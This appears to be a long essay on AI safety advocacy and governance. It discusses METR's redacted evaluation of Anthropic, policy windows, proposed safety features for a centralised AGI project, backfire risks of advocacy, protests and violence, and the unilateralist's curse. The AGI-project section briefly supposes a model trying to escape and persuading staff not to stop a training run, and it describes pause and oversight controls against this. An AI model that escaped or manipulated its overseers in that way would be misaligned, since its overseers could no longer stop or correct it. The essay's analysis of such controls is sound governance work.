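Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It could redact anything that wasn't already public, but the agreement let METR say that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redacted details might help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason for anyone worried about a race, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's business.

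In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish operations, refused Byrne's request. She broadly accepted METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made its work hard to verify. In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

### When the company can say no

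An evaluator who depends on consent can't choose which company to examine or make anyone hand over a document. Earlier in 2026, METR tested the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but any of them could have declined. The terms of access also vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different part of the August document for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the written text, and Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing, but it let them publish without redactions.

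State testers without legal powers have the same problem. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to concentrate less on verifying what companies say and to behave more like scientists, producing new evidence about the risk of losing control and publishing as much of it as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to confirm or refute. If evaluators published more evidence, rival companies could copy safety methods that work, scientists with no stake in AI could help set standards, and readers could tell rigorous evaluators from friendly ones. Six weeks after she wrote this, METR had to publish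 without most of its best evidence.

A subpoena would let Congress obtain a company's data without its consent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for the access it gave METR, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Congress would then need people who could interpret the data, and METR's staff are among the few outsiders with practice doing this.

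If the government classified the research, officials would take over Anthropic's role in deciding what evaluators see and publish. METR's staff would need security clearances, and officials might forbid them from revealing even that something was missing. The public would learn very little, but the evaluators could still influence the officials who read their secret conclusions.

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances, has advised the US government since 1960. In 1995 it concluded that the United States could keep its nuclear weapons reliable without even very small test explosions. Some Pentagon officials wanted to keep the small tests, but that August President Clinton committed to a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions. JASON gave him technical grounds for the decision, though his energy secretary was also pressing for it. In 2019 the Pentagon ended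 JASON's main contract, and the group survived because the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons took it over. Even advisers with clearances therefore depend on some part of the government being willing to keep them on.

### Counting cooling units from above

Independent researchers can use satellite pictures to study a company's data centres without its permission. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes estimates of the size of the largest ones based on satellite pictures, building permits and company announcements. Its researchers identify the cooling equipment at each site, which shows roughly how much power the site can use, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat.

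An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so a one-gigawatt site could run about 700,000 of them. The pause in Sanders's bill begins at 10^25 calculations. Running at half their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is commonly used for training, these chips could reach that threshold in about eight hours. Satellite images can therefore reveal a site capable of breaking such a rule months before it opens, but they can't show whether anyone breaks it.

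A government that wanted secrecy could classify the permits for its own project and order some American satellite companies to restrict their pictures, but a gigawatt site would still be hard to hide from foreign satellites. Tracking is therefore most useful for exposing a big centralised project, American or Chinese, that officials deny exists.

Exposure doesn't always encourage restraint. In 2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute used commercial satellite pictures to find about 120 missile silos under construction in a Chinese desert. When other private researchers found a second field weeks later, US Strategic Command, which controls America's nuclear weapons, tweeted that the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along about a growing threat. Officials who want to race could likewise cite a private map of Chinese data centres as evidence of a threat.

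### Plans ready for a crisis

The political scientist John Kingdon explained why a plan can be worth writing when no one in power wants it. Drawing on 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy, he found in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. A disaster or a worrying statistic makes officials notice a problem. Specialists refine proposals for years, sometimes before anyone has a use for them. Elections and changes in public mood affect what leaders are willing to do.

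A large change becomes possible when all three come together. Kingdon called this a policy window. Windows close quickly, because attention moves on, officials leave, or people decide they have dealt with the problem. Officials rarely have time to invent a good plan while a window is open, so they choose from existing ones. Kingdon found that researchers had more influence over which proposals officials considered than over which problems they noticed.

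The collapse of the Soviet Union created an opportunity of this kind. After the failed coup of August 1991, Ashton Carter and colleagues at Harvard studied what might happen to the Soviet nuclear arsenal if the country broke up. A proposal in Congress to spend $1 billion on aid failed in mid-November, partly because helping the Soviets was unpopular during a recession. Carter then briefed senators whom Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had brought together, and within days the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a smaller programme to secure and destroy the weapons. Nunn already wanted to help, but the Harvard study showed other senators a specific danger and specific work they could fund.

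*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) offers a plan for one possible crisis, in which the US government takes direct control of advanced AI development. The paper draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and takes no position on whether such a project is likely or wise.

Hastings-Woodhouse says there are four priorities for the project but describes only three. Its leaders should keep measuring how hard it is to control AI systems more intelligent than people. They should stay able to quit the race if the evidence shows they can't win it safely. They should plan from the start for what happens once the AI exists, including how rivals might react. Seven safety features put these priorities into practice.

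| Feature | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting to leaders | Staff report regularly, after each large increase in effective computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed ability |
| Pauses | Technical staff can halt a training run, but longer pauses need approval from more senior people |
| Board | Experts with legal powers from Congress approve or forbid major steps |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety practices, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage |
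| Geopolitics division | Staff track rivals and plan for crises such as a stolen model or a military threat |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries are obeying a treaty |
| Automated research plan | The board limits the authority of AI systems that do research, and oversight increases as they speed it up |

Several features copy methods from other dangerous work. Any Toyota assembly worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. Similarly, a junior engineer in the AI project who saw a model trying to escape could ask a designated senior colleague to stop the run. That colleague would have no contact with the model, so the model couldn't talk them out of stopping the run. The engineer would have to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams within the hour.

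False alarms would waste little time. If each of 1,000 staff raised one every hundred years, and each alarm stopped work for an hour, the project would lose about ten hours a year. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse the power to stop work, but accepts the risk because an AI might improve itself very quickly.

The board would be much harder to obtain. Staff would need approval from a supermajority of its members before training a large model or giving it new permissions. Two members of a five-person board could block a training run if a supermajority meant two thirds. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so pauses would be likely. A president who started the project to beat China would therefore have little reason to ask Congress for such a board.

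Even legal authority might not be enough. OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

Dissenters would also need stronger legal protection. American law already protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that AI risks are so uncertain that a worried engineer might not be able to prove such a danger. The paper includes a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Even with that protection, contractors could lawfully give classified information only to people cleared to receive it, such as an inspector general.

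Reporting rules and dissent channels look easier to win, since a project's managers could adopt them without Congress. Brazilian mayors similarly adopted a cheap reminder letter within their own powers. The verification project may be the best request to make now. It doesn't depend on the government running a centralised project, it could be done outside the most secret work, and the 1,200 AI workers asked for something close to it in July.

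A policy window can also help people who want to build AI faster. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for human-level AI. A frightened president could instead adopt that proposal, which is simpler than one with seven safety features.

### Captured, overruled or ignored

Insiders may come to share the aims of the organisation they meant to restrain. METR has a reason to be lenient, because the companies it assesses give it access and free use of their models. Its record so far suggests that it hasn't been. In May METR (2026) said publicly that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic nevertheless announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR's staff access like that of employees. But this evidence comes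 from one evaluator and one unusually willing company. The accord's auditors will work for companies that chose them, and some of those companies may prefer a more lenient auditor.

Leaders can also overrule insiders who keep their independence. The scientists who advised against developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had excellent access to the government, but it overruled them. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, then broke up the team in May 2024 after its two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had taken second place to products. Meselson had more success in opposing germ weapons because he could show officials that giving up the weapons served their own aims. An insider who only asks an employer to accept a loss will probably fail unless a law, a rival's agreement or public pressure makes the loss smaller.

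Safety research can have the opposite problem when companies adopt it eagerly because it helps them sell more. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, partly to make AI do what people want. The technique later helped OpenAI turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment. Christiano has argued that companies would soon have found another way to make such products and that the work did more good than harm.

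A method that makes each model safer can still raise the total risk if it leads a company to build more models. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and research halves that to 0.5%. If the company then feels safe enough to build three models in the time it would have spent on one, the risk over that period rises from 1% to about 1.5%. Donors can reduce this danger by funding work that helps people check or stop AI but does little to help build it, such as inspection methods and emergency pause procedures.

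## Can advocacy increase the danger?

Companies can use safety research to build more AI, and governments can respond to a warning in ways the advocates who gave it never wanted. These effects belong in the leverage formula's backfire term, and some have probably happened already.

### Warnings that start a race

In a footnote to *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), the philosopher David Chalmers describes discussing the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Someone asked whether the government might try to prevent advanced AI because of the danger. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. Chalmers adds that an arms race might follow once people understood what an explosion could do, since the US government would fear a Chinese superhuman AI far more than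 its own.

Tomasik quoted that footnote when a friend objected that his writing about AI arms races might lead governments to start racing earlier, leaving less time for safety work. He took this seriously enough to suggest that advocates could promote international cooperation without mentioning AI at all. But his gut feeling was that talking wasn't very risky. Films had already spread the basic idea, and governments need to know about a technology before they can design inspections for it. He also thought that a concrete arms race makes a better argument for cooperation than a vague appeal to goodwill. He expected governments that considered the problem decades early to be less likely to panic, because a country would lose little by delaying that early while negotiators talked.

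His first reasons still hold up, but the last no longer applies. A country that delays now loses some of its lead to rivals who are already close behind.

The clearest evidence that advocacy can backfire comes from the founding of AI companies. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. Altman later said that Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about AI, had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI and had helped DeepMind get funding. Dario Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

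Google was already investing heavily in AI, so nobody can say how much sooner today's models arrived because of these people. The founders can also argue that a careful company at the frontier does some good. For example, Anthropic opened its records to METR and refused the Pentagon's terms. Still, each company that began as a safer alternative became another competitor in the race.

By 2026 a general warning could add little to what governments already believed. Advocates can't alert the Pentagon to the military importance of superintelligence, because its own officers already study it. An army major had written a master's thesis on superintelligence as a military revolution (Hopkins, 2022, *Singularity Race*). *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, urges military leaders to treat the competition as "an existential contest for the future of human civilization".

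More specific messages could still do harm. A report on how a company automates its research might help other companies do the same, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's findings. Claims about a rival's intentions can also be dangerous. MINT Research's *AI in War and by the Military* summarises Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that the story of a US–China race to human-level AI is largely Western, and may come true because it excuses companies for cutting corners on safety. He points out that Chinese officials talk in public mostly about modernising their economy. Their public statements reveal little about their private plans, but an advocate who tries to get a senator's attention by saying that China is racing may make a race more likely.

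### Would a slowdown help the careless?

American campaigners for an AI slowdown would, according to one objection, mostly slow American companies, especially the careful ones that listen to them, and reckless developers would then finish first. This is one of the most serious of the many objections that Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, answers in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She took it from the blogger Scott Alexander. Grace complained that people who feared AI had hardly considered trying to slow it down. Some had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet they dismissed a slowdown as too ambitious.

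Grace replied that hurrying isn't always rational, even against a rival who might win. In one of her examples, two countries each have ten units of wealth, and building AI costs one. If either builds it, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses everything. If the world survives, a country that built AI alone takes all its rival's wealth. The table shows one country's expected gain or loss.

| | Rival waits | Rival builds |
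|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0 | −10 |
| Country builds | −1 | −6 |

Each country does best by copying the other. If both expect restraint, neither has a reason to break it, unlike in Miller's race, where both sides hurry whatever happens. With these payoffs, a country should always build if the chance of catastrophe is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Grace says her numbers are made up, and treating extinction as a loss of only ten units greatly understates the danger. If extinction is a loss of 100 units instead, a country whose rival is waiting should also wait once the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 8%.

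Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in a personal capacity, makes a similar argument and adds that a leader who doesn't believe in the danger will rush ahead no matter what the rival does. Advocates therefore have to convince both governments that the danger is real, because a promise of restraint from one won't be enough.

Grace also questioned how much the careful companies' lead is worth. If they don't know how to make a superintelligence safe, winning the race won't help. In one of her models, a country facing a reckless rival should put all its effort into safety and give up any chance of winning, even though unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. The reason is that half of the country's safety research also helps the rival, and making the rival safer is worth more than a small chance of victory. She doesn't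 trust the model much, and half seems optimistic for two hostile militaries.

Her answers are weakest for campaigns that rely on shame or boycotts, which mostly affect companies that care what safety advocates think. A well-written law would bind careless companies too. One critic of the essay feared that new rules would apply to companies that openly aim for superintelligence but not to those that say they only build powerful tools. Legislators can avoid that by basing rules on computing power or tested abilities instead of a company's stated goals.

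### Storing up a jump

A pause on training could also let computing power build up, allowing a jump in capability when training resumes. AI researchers call this buildup an overhang. Suppose that every year the leading developer's computing power doubles and better methods make each calculation three times as useful. After a two-year pause, the developer could train a model with 36 times as much effective computing power as its last one (6 × 6). Without the pause, it would have built several models in between, and people could have learned from the weaker ones before the strongest arrived.

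Such a jump matters because it could put one project far ahead of everyone else, as Yudkowsky's local strategy shows. But the pause would not make the 36-fold model arrive any earlier, and it would give safety researchers two more years to prepare. The overhang would also be smaller if the pause covered chip production, or if investors stopped buying chips that nobody could use for training.

How a pause ends matters at least as much. Carlsmith wants limits that apply again at each new level of ability, so that developers must show that one step is safe before taking the next. In the example, a regulator could allow a sixfold increase, test the resulting models for six months and then decide whether to allow the second. This would remove much of the overhang problem, but it requires a regulator that can still refuse after two years of industry pressure.

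Some people who favour slowing down would rather wait, because safety research may be more useful when scientists can study more advanced systems. A country with a short lead might therefore do best to delay only in the last stage. Grace thought this argument could support either waiting or acting soon. It now better supports acting soon, since METR's findings suggest that the last stage may be closer than it looked in 2022.

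Delay also leaves humanity exposed to other disasters that a safe superintelligence might prevent. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. On that estimate, a pause makes humanity safer overall only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points a year. He thinks that would be easy for the first few years but perhaps not for decades. He also reports an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only people alive today. About 60 million of them die each year, and Bostrom thinks many of those deaths might be preventable, so he favours a pause of a few years at most.

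Grace showed that restraint is common by listing valuable technologies that governments have held back, including human cloning and a vaccine for strep A. American regulators banned human trials of that vaccine from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Her examples show that governments can slow a technology people want, but the vaccine case also shows how much harm they can do by slowing the wrong one.

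### Threats and firebombs

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. An internal message said that a man from the campaign group Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", according to a WIRED report that Jacobine (2025) reposted in *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist*. The man had co-founded Stop AI but had said he was no longer part of it. Stop AI and PauseAI, a separate group that wants to halt advanced AI development, both condemned violence.

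On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home before dawn. Security guards put out the fire and nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas and found a document calling for the killing of AI executives and investors. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*). In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about his mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

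Fear of extinction probably helped motivate the man who attacked Sam Altman's home, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). He had posted in PauseAI's public chat forum that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he posted 34 messages there in about two years. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the attack.

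Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, published after the OpenAI lockdown, blamed such threats partly on the language of people who predict extinction. The concern is fair for listeners who already want to hurt someone. But if the warnings are accurate, keeping quiet would leave everyone in danger to reduce a much smaller risk to a few executives. Campaigners can instead explain why violence wouldn't work. Killing an executive would leave the company's chips and researchers in place and give governments a reason to put peaceful campaigners under surveillance.

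Most protests have been peaceful, though some have broken the law. In August police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). On 2 December a 22-year-old man was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*). Companies may not distinguish carefully between protesters like these and people who threaten violence. In September Anthropic was reportedly building a surveillance system to track activists opposed to AI (Krištopaitytė, 2026, *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*).

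### Do radicals hurt moderates?

A movement's radicals can help or hurt its moderates, which is known as the radical flank effect. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, says that radicals can draw attention to a subject, but that violence can taint everyone who works on it. Her example of a benefit is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021. The public disliked the tactic and the group said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits the group with making home insulation a prominent issue, which more moderate groups then used to win policy changes.

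Two studies partly support her. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg asked about 2,800 people to read about invented animal rights and climate groups. Readers supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Social Change Lab surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after climate protesters disrupted London's orbital motorway. People who became more aware of the protesters also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Neither study measured whether a government changed a policy.

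The evidence on serious violence is much less favourable. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared mass nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that an armed wing gave them no overall advantage and tended to reduce participation. Wasow found that violent protests in the 1960s moved white voters away from the party that supported civil rights.

These findings suggest that AI moderates could gain from disruptive but peaceful protest, provided the public can tell the groups apart, which may be difficult. After the attack on Altman's home, *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) had to explain to readers that the two groups were different. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, and such a rule helps more if the group publicises it before anything goes wrong.

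### Taking sides, or helping China

A movement can also lose influence by becoming tied to one political party. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that this had happened to climate change in America and that his group had to avoid it "at all costs". The writer Anton Leicht doubts the group can avoid it, because he expects a mass movement to adopt crude slogans and unworkable proposals. A party that is closely identified with an issue may pass strong laws on it, but its opponents then have a reason to undo them, much as Trump revoked Biden's AI safety order.

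By late 2026 the risk of a partisan split was growing, because Sanders and Casar had made a ban on superintelligence a cause of the left and the Democrats had won Congress. The coalition behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration is a partial defence, since Republican senators can see that Steve Bannon signed it. Advocates could do more by giving Republicans a bill of their own to sponsor, even if it differs from Casar's.

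According to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House say that the Future of Life Institute's "doomerism" would slow American innovation and cede ground to China. This objection is related to the case against AI arms control, but it also applies to domestic rules.

The strength of the charge depends on what an advocate wants. A rule that makes companies report accidents delays them very little. But if the United States alone stopped training new models for two years, it would almost certainly lose its lead, which MIRI's treaty researchers estimate at about six months. Carlsmith, who supports restraint, thinks safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit this drawback. If an authoritarian government controlled a superintelligence, it might keep power permanently. Advocates can answer most of the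 charge by asking for limits that take effect only when China accepts them too, though they would then have to wait for China to agree.

### Who controls the controllers?

Advocates who ask the state to take control of AI could also give a few people too much power. Tomasik feared that governments might use AI for totalitarian purposes. A president who took over the leading companies to make AI safe would also acquire their most capable systems, and the next president would inherit them.

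A national regulator doesn't need that much power. Carlsmith points out that the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and airlines can still choose among several manufacturers. An AI regulator could likewise forbid a dangerous training run without owning the model.

The two roles are much harder to separate internationally. Suppose an international body had to decide whether an American company could safely train its next model. Its inspectors would need to see the company's secret methods, and the US government would worry that some of the inspectors worked for the Chinese government. Governments could solve this by putting all the research into one shared project, or by letting one powerful country police the rest, but either solution would concentrate power. A simple ban wouldn't require inspectors to judge new models, but it would provide no safe way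 to resume development.

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight between several independent bodies, setting an end date for their powers and requiring them to work in the open. These protections could weaken the limits on AI, since a determined company would have more officials to lobby and could wait for the powers to expire. But an unregulated race could also give one company or government overwhelming power, so leaving AI alone wouldn't remove that danger.

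Regulation can entrench large companies even if the government never takes control. If an outside audit costs $5 million, it adds 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. California's SB 53 largely avoids this by covering only models trained with enormous computing power and reserving its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Having fewer companies at the frontier may be an advantage for someone worried about an intelligence explosion. But the remaining companies would have more money and fewer opponents when lobbying to weaken the rules.

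### When the most optimistic group decides

Advocates rarely agree about which of these risks are serious, and sometimes one group can act without the others' consent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the resulting problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several groups can each take the same action alone, the action happens if even one of them thinks it is a good idea. The most optimistic group therefore makes the decision, and it is also the most likely to have underestimated the harm.

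Suppose ten safety groups independently discover a method that makes AI much better at research. Each considers publishing it to prove how close the danger is. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each group has an independent 10% chance of concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one publishes is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). With twenty groups it is 88%. Real groups read the same essays and talk to the same people, so they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance that at least one publishes would be lower.

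Physicists faced a similar choice in 1939. Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish results suggesting that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, because he feared Germany would use them to build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Within days, German scientists wrote to their government about the possibility of nuclear explosives. Szilard and others later persuaded journals to record when papers arrived but delay printing them. As Grace notes, this let scientists keep credit for their discoveries without revealing them, and AI researchers could do the same with dangerous results.

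Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that groups share their reasoning before acting, or follow the majority. If the ten groups voted and published only when at least six were in favour, the chance of a mistake would fall from 65% to about one in 7,000, assuming their errors were independent. A group that can't consult the others can at least ask why none of them has acted already. The founders of a new AI company should ask this too, since many people who shared their fears chose not to start one.

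Laws are less prone to the unilateralist's curse because many people have to agree before one passes. When every member of a group has a veto, the group has the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member can block useful actions.

Deferring to the majority can also keep a group from correcting a mistake. Grace described a near-taboo among people worried about AI on discussing a slowdown. If they had voted on the idea in 2020, they might have rejected it without much thought. Groups should therefore save such votes for actions they can't take back, such as publishing a dangerous method. Nobody needs permission to publish an essay that argues for slower AI, because other people can read it and disagree before a government acts on it.
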